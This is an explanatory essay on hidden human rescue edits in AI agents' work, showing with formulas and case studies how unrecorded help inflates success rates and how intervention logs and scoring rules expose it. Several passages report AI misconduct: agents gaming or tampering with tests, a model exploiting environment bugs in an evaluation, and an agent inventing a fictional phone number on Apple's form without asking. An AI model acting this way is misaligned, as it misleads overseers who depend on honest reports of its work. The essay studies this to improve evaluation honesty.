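# Hidden human rescue edits in AI agents' work: how they inflate apparent capability and how audit trails expose them

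## What a hidden rescue edit is and why supervisors make them

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that carries out a task over many steps by using tools to do things like edit files, run commands and fill in web forms. A person usually supervises the agent and steps in when the work goes wrong, sometimes by doing part of the agent's job. In a rescue edit, a human supplies or repairs a step that was part of the agent's task. The edit is hidden when the people who rely on the result have no way to see it, so they credit the agent with work it did not do.

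In an invented but ordinary case, a supervisor asks an agent to build a small booking app for a dental practice and put it online. Over forty minutes, the agent writes the pages, creates the database, runs its own tests and uploads everything to a server. But it never enters the database address in the server's settings panel, so the live booking page shows an error. The supervisor notices, pastes in the address and restarts the server, which takes two minutes. The page then works, and the supervisor's weekly report lists the app as "completed by the agent".

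Almost everything in that entry is true, including that the agent wrote the app. But someone who reads the report and decides to let the agent put ten more apps online overnight cannot know that it has not yet put one online by itself.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the final output. The transcript is the step-by-step log of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. The supervisor is the person who watches a run and can approve, reject, advise, edit or take over. An intervention is anything a human does during or after a run that changes its course or output. In the dental case, the transcript ends with the agent's upload because the supervisor worked in a separate browser tab. Even a careful reader of the whole log would see that the agent left the website broken, but not why it works today.

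### How much of the task the human supplies

People put many things into an agent's work besides repairs. The table orders them roughly by how much of the task the human provides.

| Human input | In the booking-app case | Rescue edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Renting the server and giving the agent a login | No: it comes before the run |
| Clearing an incidental obstacle | Solving a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps automated programs out, on the hosting company's website | No |
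| Approval | Allowing the agent to publish the site as it stands | No |
| Hint | Telling the agent to look at the server settings again | No, though the human has found the fault |
| Choosing among outputs | Running the agent three times and keeping the version that works | No, though two failures drop out of sight |
| Edit | Pasting in the missing address | Yes |
| Takeover | Stopping the agent and putting the app online by hand | Yes |

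Whether pasting an address counts as a rescue depends on what the agent was told to do. If the instruction had been to write the app and leave the database connection to the supervisor, the same two-minute edit would have been the supervisor's part of the job. Many instructions don't specify the agent's share of the work clearly enough to determine whether an edit is a rescue.

The boundary is also unclear for incidental obstacles, which are barriers unrelated to the ability being tested. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's App Store review. They let humans handle two-factor login prompts, which Apple's software stops automated programs from clicking, and restart the program that ran the agent after it crashed. Neither problem had much to do with whether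 the agent could publish an app. But another team could have counted the crash against the agent, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that classing it as an infrastructure fault was a judgement call.

In the same run, the agent lost track of login details it had received earlier and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them. The agent then searched its memory, found a stored access key in the expected place and continued with that, without ever logging in by hand. This was a hint rather than a rescue edit because the agent did the step itself, but Kapoor and colleagues still counted it as the one intervention that reflected a limitation of the agent. If the team member had logged in for the agent, that would have been a rescue edit. A hint can also become one if it leaves the agent too little to work out, as when a message dictates the exact address and the exact field to paste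 it into.

The little evidence on the mix of human input comes mostly from software projects, where agents submit pull requests (proposed code changes that others can review before accepting them). *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study by Khelifi and colleagues that compared agents' pull requests with human ones. People intervened in a smaller share of the agents' requests, and most of the interventions were guidance, such as explaining a project's conventions, which mostly counts as hints on the scale above. This does not show that silent repairs are rare, because they, unlike guidance, can work without being written down.

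Published demonstrations of agents tend to describe the human's role in a word or two, if at all. Kapoor and colleagues classified that role in ten demonstrations as setup only in five, monitoring in two, collaborative in two and mixed in one. "Collaborative" could cover anything from giving a few hints to taking over the task.

### Roles, autonomy and capability

What a supervisor may do also depends on the design of the agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents into five levels by the role that the user plays:

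1. As an operator, the user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the doing with the agent, may change its contributions and may take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and direction while the agent leads. There may be no way to edit its output directly or to take control.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it meets a blocker that it cannot resolve, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action.
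5. As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

Edits and takeovers are a normal part of the first two roles. The other three allow few or none through the agent's own interface, but a supervisor with the server password can repair almost anything after the run. The booking app's supervisor was nominally an approver but acted as a collaborator for two minutes, then wrote the report as if they had only observed.

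Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They treat it as the developer's choice, separate from capability, which is what the agent can do. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. After reading 695 documented incidents, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly describe autonomy in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* as how much work the system does between points of human involvement, which can vary even for the same model on the same task.

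Human involvement does not in itself count against an agent. When the design requires the supervisor to click "approve" before the site goes live, nobody can infer from the click whether the agent could have managed without it. A rescue edit is more informative because it happens when the agent has left a step undone or done it badly. Leaving it out of the report misstates both how much the agent can do and how much human attention the result took.

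Two AI companies have published figures that partly separate agents' success from human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded increasingly often at tasks from the company's researchers. It also reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, which the success rate alone would not show. This figure doesn't distinguish a one-line hint from a rewritten file, since each counts as one intervention. Anthropic studied how its own staff used Claude Code, its coding agent, between August and December. Success on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions matters because success could also have doubled if people had been helping twice as much.

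### Why the edit goes unrecorded

Even an honest supervisor has reasons to do this. Pasting in the address takes two minutes, while reporting the failure means describing it, deciding whose fault it was, and perhaps sending the agent back for another attempt and checking the result again. The dental practice wants the page by Monday. The supervisor may well have proposed using the agent, or may have a target for tasks that agents complete, so each task marked "completed" reflects well on both the supervisor and the agent.

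These motives are inferences from how workplaces usually run, not findings from a survey of supervisors. Such a survey would be hard to conduct because people forget two-minute fixes. Better evidence supports a more mundane explanation, that the tools often have no place to record rescue edits.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tried to establish who wrote the code in 6,774 agent pull requests that popular open-source projects had accepted. They worked from commits, the saved changes that make up a pull request, each of which carries an author's name. This failed for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because its commits appear under the login of the developer who uses it, and fewer than 2% carry any mark of the agent. A developer's repair therefore looks the same in the record as the agent's own work, and the researchers had to exclude Codex, the largest group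 in their data, from that part of the analysis.

They could do more with the four other agents. In 54.1% of those pull requests, every commit carried a sign of the agent. The rest contained at least one commit from a person, another automated tool, or the agent without its usual mark, and the data don't always show which. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that such records show who committed a change, not necessarily who wrote it. The records can also credit the agent with a person's work. If a developer corrects a file in the agent's working folder and the agent then commits all the changes, the correction is recorded under the agent's name.

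Records of failures have the same gap. Wang and colleagues drew their 695 incidents from the two main public repositories of AI incidents and found that neither has a field for the agent's level of autonomy or for how many actions it took after the last human input. They coded 224 of the incidents as cases of unclear provenance, in which people could not tell where information came from or whether a human had checked it. In several of their examples, readers assumed human work or a human check where there was none, which is the reverse of a rescue edit, but much the same information was missing.

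Supervisors also have a legal reason to fix an agent's code. Treude, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that the terms of service of coding agents consistently make the user legally responsible for the generated code. Someone who must answer for the code will want to fix it, and may see no more reason to log the fix than to log a correction to their own typing.

Deliberate concealment is different from an honest failure to record an edit. Suppose a colleague asks the supervisor whether the agent got the app online by itself. An honest supervisor who never recorded the edit will say no, the database address was missing. One who is concealing it will say yes, or will already have removed the entry that shows otherwise. The extreme case is fraud, where a company sells human labour as automation. Whatever the motive, the reader of the weekly report is equally misled, and a success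 rate based on such reports is too high. A box for human edits on the form would probably catch many honest omissions, but it wouldn't stop someone who is willing to leave it empty.

### When only the product matters

One could object that rescue edits are just ordinary teamwork. The dental practice asked for a booking page and got one. It has no more reason to care who typed the database address than it would if two human programmers had built the page, and nobody expects a carpenter to list the apprentice's mistakes.

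The record of software work gives this view some support. Developers routinely revise each other's code, and according to *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) they revise agents' code about as much: pull requests of both kinds took a median of two further commits before acceptance. People also keep changing agents' code long after it is accepted. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Sawada and colleagues, who followed 508 agent-generated files and found that humans made 83.2% of all commits to them. Human editing is so common in software that it is not in itself evidence of dishonesty. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that not every deployment of an agent is an evaluation. Their example is Anthropic's use of agents to look for security holes in the Firefox browser, where the main aim was to ship fixes. They would treat such a project as evidence of what agents can do only if it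 documented the agent's role systematically and publicly.

The objection seems right if the booking page is all anyone will ever want from that run, because then the hidden edit harms nobody. But who connected the database matters a great deal when someone uses the result as evidence about the agent, whether to decide that the next app needs no supervisor, choose between two products, calculate a success rate, or pick examples for training a later model.

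The objection's weak point is that the two uses are hard to keep apart in practice. The supervisor wrote "completed by the agent" for a manager who cared only about the page. Six months later an analyst counts such entries to measure the agent's performance, and by then the supervisor may not remember the settings panel. When making an edit, a supervisor cannot know which entries someone will later count. Noting that the database address was entered by hand takes ten seconds, but reconstructing that fact later may be impossible. This is a reason to record edits even on jobs where only the product seems to matter, though it hardly applies to every minor fix, such as a corrected comma.

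## How unrecorded help raises a measured success rate

The headline success rate, S, is the share of runs recorded as "completed by the agent", whoever did the work. Someone deciding whether an agent can work unsupervised needs the unaided success rate, p, which is the share of runs the agent would complete with no intervention. The gap between S and p depends on the rescue rate, r, which is the chance that a human repairs a given failure and the run then counts as a success.

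An agent completes a share p of its runs alone. It would fail the remaining 1 − p, and humans turn a fraction r of those failures into reported successes. So:

S = p + (1 − p)r

Suppose an agent can put 40% of booking apps online alone, and supervisors repair half of its failures. Out of 100 apps, 40 work without help and 60 don't. The supervisors fix 30 of the 60, so the weekly reports list 70 successes. An analyst who knows the rescue rate can undo this by solving the equation for p:

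p = (S − r)/(1 − r)

With S = 0.7 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, as it should. But if the edits are hidden, the analyst knows only S. If nobody repaired anything, p is 70%. If supervisors repaired a quarter of the failures, p is 60%, and if they repaired 70% of them, p is zero and the agent has never finished an app without help. All of these fit the reports equally well. Counting more runs doesn't help, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of S more precise.

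Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass-or-fail score leaves out the actions behind the result. Their examples of inflated scores involve agents that look up the answers, take shortcuts or tamper with the scoring code. A hidden human repair also inflates the score, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

The formula also shows who gains most. Rearranged, it reads 1 − S = (1 − p)(1 − r), so repairs shrink every agent's failure rate by the same factor. At a rescue rate of one half, an agent with p = 0.4 reports 70% and one with p = 0.8 reports 90%. The weaker agent has gained 30 points and the stronger one 10, and the gap between them has halved. A change in r can also pass for progress: if supervisors start repairing three quarters of the weaker agent's failures instead of half, its headline rate goes from 70%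 to 85% while the agent stays the same. (Supervisors can raise S without editing anything, too, by rejecting attempts until one passes.)

In *CowPilot*, Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) measured success with and without help. CowPilot is a browser extension in which an agent proposes each action on a website, and a person can pause it, do some steps by hand and then give control back. Three of the researchers acted as the human user on 27 web tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agent completed 48% of the tasks alone and 95% with help, which implies a rescue rate of about 90%. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it completed 4% alone and 81% with help, a rescue rate of about 80%. Help narrowed the gap between the two agents from 44 points to 14. Anyone who saw only the success rates with help would think the agents were roughly comparable, although humans did 15% of the steps with GPT-4o and nearly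 half with Llama.

This test was small and used models that are now old, and the humans were researchers who knew the system well. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks in six areas, such as airline bookings and coding. Working with a human as an equal partner recovered up to 65.4% of the tasks that had failed without one, but the human's help included answering questions and approving actions as well as taking over. In both studies, the help was open. There seems to be no published rescue rate for hidden edits in ordinary work, so any value of r there is a guess.

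### Repairs along a chain of steps

Supervisors mostly repair single steps rather than whole runs, but these small repairs add up quickly. Suppose putting the booking app online takes 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single failed step ruins the run. Without help, the agent's success rate is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Now a supervisor repairs 80% of the failed steps. By the same formula, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, so the agent completes all 20 steps 82% of the time. The supervisor makes about 0.7 repairs per run, since each step has a 4% chance of being repaired and the average run lasts about 18 steps. More than half of the reported successes (46 of the 82 percentage points) contain at least one repair.

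The length of task that the agent completes half the time grows even more. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), an agent that gets each step right with probability a reaches a success rate s on tasks of ln(s)/ln(a) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm. For s = 0.5, raising a from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the task length from 13.5 steps to 69.

| Share of failed steps repaired | Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Length completed half the time | Repairs per run |
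|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% | 13.5 steps | 0 |
| 50% | 97.5% | 60% | 27 steps | 0.4 |
| 80% | 99% | 82% | 69 steps | 0.7 |
| 95% | 99.75% | 95% | 277 steps | 0.9 |

Repairing a fraction r of failed steps cuts the error rate per step to (1 − r) times its original value. The half-success length is nearly inversely proportional to that rate, so it grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − r). Repairing 80% of failed steps makes the agent look able to handle tasks five times as long. A supervisor who does this would remember fixing something on most runs, but only a little each time.

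In CowPilot, people intervened 0.73 times per run with GPT-4o, and success rose by 47 points. The invented example's numbers are nearly identical, partly by luck, but the CowPilot result suggests that less than one repair per run can double a success rate in practice.

### When steps depend on one another

The chain calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, that the agent never recovers from a mistake on its own, and that a repair leaves the agent in as good a position as doing the step correctly. All of these assumptions can fail for real agents, and some failures make the calculated result too high while others make it too low.

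Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant over a long task. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. Almost every model got the first step right, but even the best of this group fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors. The models did worse at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, but even with an error-free history they did worse than at the start. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason at length before answering.

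If the supervisor fixes the server in another browser tab, outside the agent's view, the agent's history still contains the mistake. A model that repeats its errors would then do worse on later steps than the 99% calculation assumes, and S would be below 82%. A repair that also corrects the history would avoid this. Nobody in the experiment secretly repaired an agent's work, so this is an inference from how the models reacted to planted errors.

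Differences between tasks matter more for the gap between S and p. Suppose half of the 20-step tasks have no failures, and each step in the other half fails 10% of the time. The average failure rate is still 5% per step. With 80% of failures repaired, the headline rate is 83%, almost the same as before. But the unaided rate is now 56%, not 36%, because more of the failures fall in tasks that would have failed without them. Someone who knew the average step accuracy and the exact rescue rate would still underestimate p by 20 points if they assumed that all tasks were alike.

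Measurements of real agents suggest that something like this happens. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute that the task would take a human. If so, the longest task that the agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found it to be only a quarter to a sixth as long. The risk may fall as a task goes on, or some tasks may be much harder than others of the same length.

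Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that even perfectly precise data on success rates by task length cannot show which explanation is right. Running each task several times can help, because it shows whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. In Zhao's model, the accumulated risk over a task of length t is proportional to t^k. The risk per minute is constant if k = 1, rises during the task if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1.

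Zhao doesn't discuss human help, but it takes only a little algebra to add it. If supervisors repair a share r of failures as they occur, the accumulated risk drops to (1 − r) times its old value. The agent then reaches the same success rate on tasks that are longer by this factor:

(1/(1 − r))^(1/k)

This holds even if tasks differ in difficulty, as long as r is the same for all of them. At r = 0.8, the factor is 5 if the risk is constant, as in the chain of 20 steps, 2.2 if k = 2, and 25 if k = 0.5. Zhao converts another group's analysis of repeated runs into an average 1/k of about 0.6, which would put the factor near 2.7. That number depends on strong assumptions, including that runs of the same task are independent. Zhao also cautions that a k above 1 may only mean that human working time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent. I would treat "five times as long" as a rough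 guide, not as a correction to apply to published figures.

### Scoring the runs that a human touched

If supervisors do record their interventions, the analyst must decide how to treat those runs. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. Without help, it completes 55 and fails 20. A human intervenes in the other 25, and 20 of those succeed.

| Treatment of the 25 touched runs | Result | When it equals the unaided rate |
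|---|---|---|
| Score them as they ended | 75/100 = 75% | If 20 of the 25 would have succeeded anyway |
| Count them as failures | 55/100 = 55% | If none would have succeeded |
| Discard them | 55/75 = 73% | If about 18 would have succeeded, the same rate as for untouched runs |
| Give bounds on p | 55% to 80% | The range always contains it, if every touch is on record |

The upper bound is 80% rather than 75% because the five touched runs that failed might have succeeded without human intervention. The width of the range equals the share of runs touched, which is 25 points here. An analyst can narrow the range by rerunning some of the touched tasks without help.

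Discarding the runs that supervisors touched usually overstates the agent's success rate. Supervisors step in when a run is going badly, so the runs they touch would have failed more often than the rest. Suppose they touch 25 of 100 runs, and 55 of the other 75 succeed. Discarding the touched runs gives a success rate of 73%. If only 5 of the 25 would have succeeded without help, the unaided rate is 60%, which is 13 points lower.

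Discarding the helped runs can even reverse a ranking. Suppose supervisors watch a weaker agent more closely and step in on 55 of its 100 runs, all 55 of which would have failed without help. The agent completes 40 of the remaining 45 alone. Counting only those 45 runs gives it a success rate of 89%, against 73% for the better agent.

Bounds can also be wrong if some edits stay hidden. Suppose the first agent's supervisors recorded only 10 of their 25 interventions, and all 15 unrecorded ones ended in success. The analyst now sees 70 apparently unaided successes, 20 failures and 10 touched runs, and reports that p lies between 70% and 80%. This range is narrower than the 55% to 80% that a complete record would give, and it may exclude the true value.

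Medical researchers have long had a similar problem. In a trial of a painkiller, some patients get so little relief that doctors must give them another drug, called rescue medication. The patient may then feel better, but not because of the drug under test. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), US guidance that adopts an international standard, calls this an intercurrent event: something that happens after treatment starts and affects what the measurements mean, or whether they exist at all. It describes five strategies, which carry over to agents fairly well:

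- Treatment policy: use the patient's outcome whether or not they took the extra drug. For the 100 runs this gives 75%, which is a fair measure of the agent and its supervisors as a team.
- Composite variable: make the event part of the outcome, so that needing rescue counts as failure. This gives 55%.
- Hypothetical: ask what the outcome would have been in a specified situation, for instance if no extra drug had been available. For agents, that is p.
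- While on treatment: use only what happened before the event. One could score how far the agent had got when the human stepped in.
- Principal stratum: study only the patients who would, or would not, have the event under a given treatment. The counterpart is the set of tasks on which the agent would never have prompted a supervisor to step in.

The FDA warns against confusing the last strategy with discarding the touched runs. The patients who need rescue on one drug are often different from those who need it on another, so comparing only the patients who remain mixes the drugs' effects with differences between the patients. The same problem distorted the ranking above, where the weaker agent's remaining tasks were mostly the ones that were easy for it.

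Under the guidance, researchers should also state exactly which hypothetical they mean. "If the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that none is available or that this patient doesn't need any. "If the supervisor had not edited the settings" is ambiguous in the same way, because the agent might have been left to fail or might have entered the address itself, and only the first reading gives p.

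Fleming, in a 2025 article, regretted that many trials now analyse their main outcomes with the hypothetical, while-on-treatment or principal-stratum strategies, which rely on events after patients have been assigned to a treatment. People who evaluate agents have an advantage because they can often reset the task and run the agent again with nobody helping, whereas a doctor cannot put a patient back to the first day and withhold the rescue drug. The FDA's advice for trials that count every outcome regardless of extra medication would be even easier to follow: also report the proportion of patients who took it. For agents, that would mean writing "75%, with a human touching 25% of runs".

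Manufacturers make much the same distinction. If 100 parts enter a process and 90 leave it in good order, 5 of them after repair, the final yield is 90% and the first-pass yield is 85%. For a process with several stages, engineers multiply the stages' first-pass yields, as in the calculation that gave 36% for the 20-step run. The final yield alone does not show how much a factory spends on repairs.

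The choice of scoring rule can change a result by far more than 20 points. METR (2026), a research organisation, faced a similar choice when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, though the problem was cheating by the model rather than human help. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. METR measures the task length, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time.

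Counting the cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because this left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Rescue edits could make an estimate similarly unreliable if, as seems likely, supervisors step in mostly on long tasks.

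### Edits that make things worse

So far every human edit has either helped or made no difference. People also break things, and an agent may then build on the broken part. Let h be the chance that an intervention spoils a run that the agent would have completed alone. The formula becomes:

S = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

Human edits now raise the headline rate only if (1 − p)r is larger than ph. This condition is easy to meet for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time. For one that succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of rescuing a failure must be more than nine times the chance of spoiling a success, because the agent has nine successes for every failure.

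In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied how coding agents cope when a user's edit is wrong. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects with tests that check each fix. For each task, they compared attempts by three different models to identify which parts of the code mattered. A separate agent then wrote a small, plausible change to that code, seven lines on average, that conflicted with the fix. The tests had to fail with the wrong edit alone, pass with the known correct fix, and fail with both together, so that an agent could not succeed by ignoring the edit.

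When the agent reached the relevant code, the evaluation software applied the edit, up to three times per run, with a message presenting it as the user's work. For the 4% of tasks with no suitable edit, the agent got only messages. Nine models attempted the tasks three times with the edits and three times without. The analysis followed the treatment-policy approach, keeping every run, including the 6.4% in which no edit changed the code.

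The edits lowered the bug-fix rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points, from 80.5% to 79.2%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5, from 57.2% to 40.7%. MiniMax M2.7 dropped from third place to eighth. Tan and colleagues found that 63.3% of the runs that failed on tasks the model had previously solved still contained the user's conflicting code at the end.

With four of the models, the researchers also applied the wrong edit without any message. All four did worse, by 1.0 to 9.5 points, so an edit can hurt an agent's performance even when nobody tells the agent about it. In another test, seven models received small edits that did not conflict with the task, and the average change was only 0.1 points. The harm therefore came from the content of the wrong edit, not from the mere fact that someone had changed the code.

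The 7.7 points come from simulated users making edits that Tan and colleagues designed to conflict with the task, so they don't estimate the harm that ordinary supervisors do. A supervisor who pastes in a missing database address is trying to help and usually will. But Tan and colleagues also analyzed recorded coding sessions and found that users changed the code in 59% of them, which suggests there are many opportunities for mistakes. Wu and colleagues likewise found that giving the human more authority brought diminishing and sometimes negative returns.

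Harmful edits also weaken what an analyst can conclude from S alone. If edits only help, an agent with a headline rate of 70% has an unaided rate of at most 70%. That upper limit no longer holds if edits sometimes hurt, because the agent might have done better alone.

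## Evaluations that allow help and count it

Suppose the company that hosts the dental practice's booking app shows a CAPTCHA to every new customer. An agent that cannot pass it cannot put an app online without help. If the evaluator forbids all help, two such agents will both score 0%, even if one writes excellent apps and the other writes broken ones. If a person solves the CAPTCHA each time, the evaluator can see how the two agents handle everything after it.

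Kapoor and colleagues note that agents' scores on web benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, depend partly on how often the agents meet CAPTCHAs. They also want to know the most that agents can do under favourable conditions, because those abilities may soon become widespread and companies and governments need time to prepare. Evaluators can clear obstacles by hand when they run a single task, but doing so across hundreds is impractical.

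Feng and colleagues give a safety reason for allowing help in evaluations. Some AI companies treat an agent's ability to finish certain tasks alone, such as earning its own income, as a risk threshold. An agent that fails alone but succeeds once someone clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click, and a test that allows no help would miss that risk.

Some evaluators generally forbid human help but make exceptions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes runs in which human overseers generally gave no assistance but did override refusals. When the model wrote that it could not complete a task, they replaced the sentence with one announcing a plan and let the model continue. In one run, which tested targeted phishing, they overrode ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions. The overseers did none of the phishing themselves, but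 the result shows what the agent can do for someone able to remove its refusals, which is more than an ordinary user would get.

### Five interventions on the way to the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app as the first experiment in a planned series called CRUX. They already knew that agents could write software and wanted to find out whether one could handle the paperwork of publishing it. So they asked for a simple app and made the agent responsible for every step except the two that Apple reserves for people: opening the developer account and starting the public release.

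The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model work on a computer for days at a time. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The researchers spent about eight hours on the setup and did two dry runs to find faults in it before the real run.

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later, and it is now in the App Store. Its sound switch does nothing and one of its store screenshots has formatting errors, so Apple's approval was a fairly weak check on quality.

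Humans stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these interventions to Apple's rules or to infrastructure: the restart after the crash, the two-factor login prompts, and the approval required before release. The fifth was the hint about the lost login details, which they report as "a single avoidable manual intervention".

Reclassifying the crash would double that number. Someone deciding whether to use this model with OpenClaw should probably count the crash, since it would interrupt their work too, but someone interested only in the model should not. The researchers disclosed the crash, so either reader can redo the count.

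The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to subordinate agents and shortened its notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Keeping humans out of a run can be expensive, since a person could have watched the inbox for almost nothing.

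### The phone number nobody gave it

Apple's review form also asked for a phone number. The agent entered one from a range reserved for fiction, although it had asked for help with its login details earlier in the run. Apple approved the app, and the researchers discovered the fake number only when they later read the logs.

Kapoor and colleagues suggest that their own evaluation may have encouraged this. They told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable human input, but that it could freely hand over tasks such as CAPTCHAs. They added the exemption because an agent penalized for asking might not ask even when it should. Neither instruction clearly covered the phone number. Asking for it would have been sensible, but would have added another visible request.

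This explanation is plausible but untested, because there was only one run and no comparison in which nobody counted requests. Agents also guess at missing information in other settings. In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) removed a few critical details from tasks that leading agents solve up to 89% of the time. Success fell to as low as 4%, and the agents filled the gaps with assumptions without flagging any uncertainty.

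Coding agents often fail to make up for missing information even when they can ask a human for it. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-Dynamics* that agents with full information solve 80–90% of the problems in at least one of three attempts, while the best agents with partial information and a tool for questioning a human solve about 30%. A general reluctance to ask could therefore explain the fictional phone number, even if counting requests had no effect. Repeating the App Store task several times with and without the warning about human input would help separate these explanations.

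Whatever the cause, inventing a number made the agent's intervention count look better. If the agent had asked for the number, the researchers would have logged six interventions instead of five, but the agent would have done the job more honestly. Counting requests penalises an agent as much for a necessary question as for a lazy one, and not at all for a silent guess.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) proposes a score that combines precision and recall. Roughly, precision is the share of an agent's questions that were necessary, and recall is the share of the necessary questions that it asked. An agent cannot get a good score by asking about everything, which lowers its precision, or by asking nothing, which lowers its recall.

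The App Store agent asked for login details it already had and didn't ask for a phone number it apparently lacked. On those two occasions it would score zero for both precision and recall, although a simple count of its requests would be one. The paper also reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model to improve this score made it better at both asking and finishing tasks.

### What evaluators write down about their help

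Kapoor and colleagues conclude from the experiment that evaluations should allow human help with incidental obstacles but record exactly when, why and how people step in. Readers should be able to judge the agent's autonomy separately from the help it received.

They found few examples of this when they surveyed other open-world evaluations, their name for long, realistic tasks that researchers study closely in small numbers. Almost every published evaluation lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or a report of cost alongside capability.

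Some of the labels for the human's role in the paper's own survey are also hard to interpret. An experiment in which Claude played a Pokémon game is labeled "setup-only", but elsewhere the paper lists it among tasks with human intervention. A project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is labeled "collaborative", though by the paper's account he gave the agent full autonomy to adjust the training of a small language model. Both labels may have good explanations, but readers can't work them out from the table.

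The one experiment with a "mixed" role is more informative because the researchers reported results with and without human guidance, so readers can see what the guidance added. Papailiopoulos and colleagues asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and produced solutions that gamed the test. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and the network handled multi-step calculations absent from its training.

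*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a later CRUX experiment that followed the documentation rule. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and more for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

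The researchers list three interventions. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours, and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were almost unreadable. Elsewhere they mention providing credentials and setting up the code repository. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did the extra experiments and the rewriting themselves, so none of this help was a rescue edit. The help makes the negative result more convincing, because the agents failed even with an extra day and a second chance at the writing. A success after the same help would have been harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that the agents did all the engineering without human help, which is true only if the OpenClaw bug was incidental.

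That bug also shows how arbitrary a count of interventions can be. After the researchers' fix, the software automatically reset the agent's session whenever the fault recurred, which happened 14 times in one run and five in the other. The record shows one intervention, but it would show 19 if a person had done each reset by hand.

The leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, has a similar case. According to a note that Kirgis and colleagues quote, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their own experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, a program restarted the agent if it stopped early. Automating this help removes it from the count of human interventions, even if the model needs it just as often. Two counts are therefore comparable only if both evaluators use the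 same definition of what belongs to the agent and what is human help.

### Finding the least help that is enough

Feng and colleagues propose a more systematic method, which they call an assisted evaluation. The agent attempts a set of tasks while a standby user, either a person or another AI system, is available to help. The evaluator chooses a pass mark, T, in advance and then increases the help in rounds:

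1. The agent works with no help. If it reaches T, it belongs at level 5 of their autonomy scale, where the user only observes.
2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, as at level 4.
3. If that isn't enough, the user also gives the feedback and direction of level 3. Later rounds add the shared work of level 2 and finally the close control of level 1.
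4. The user logs every contribution. The evaluator reads the log of the round in which the agent reached T and assigns the level that best fits the help it needed.

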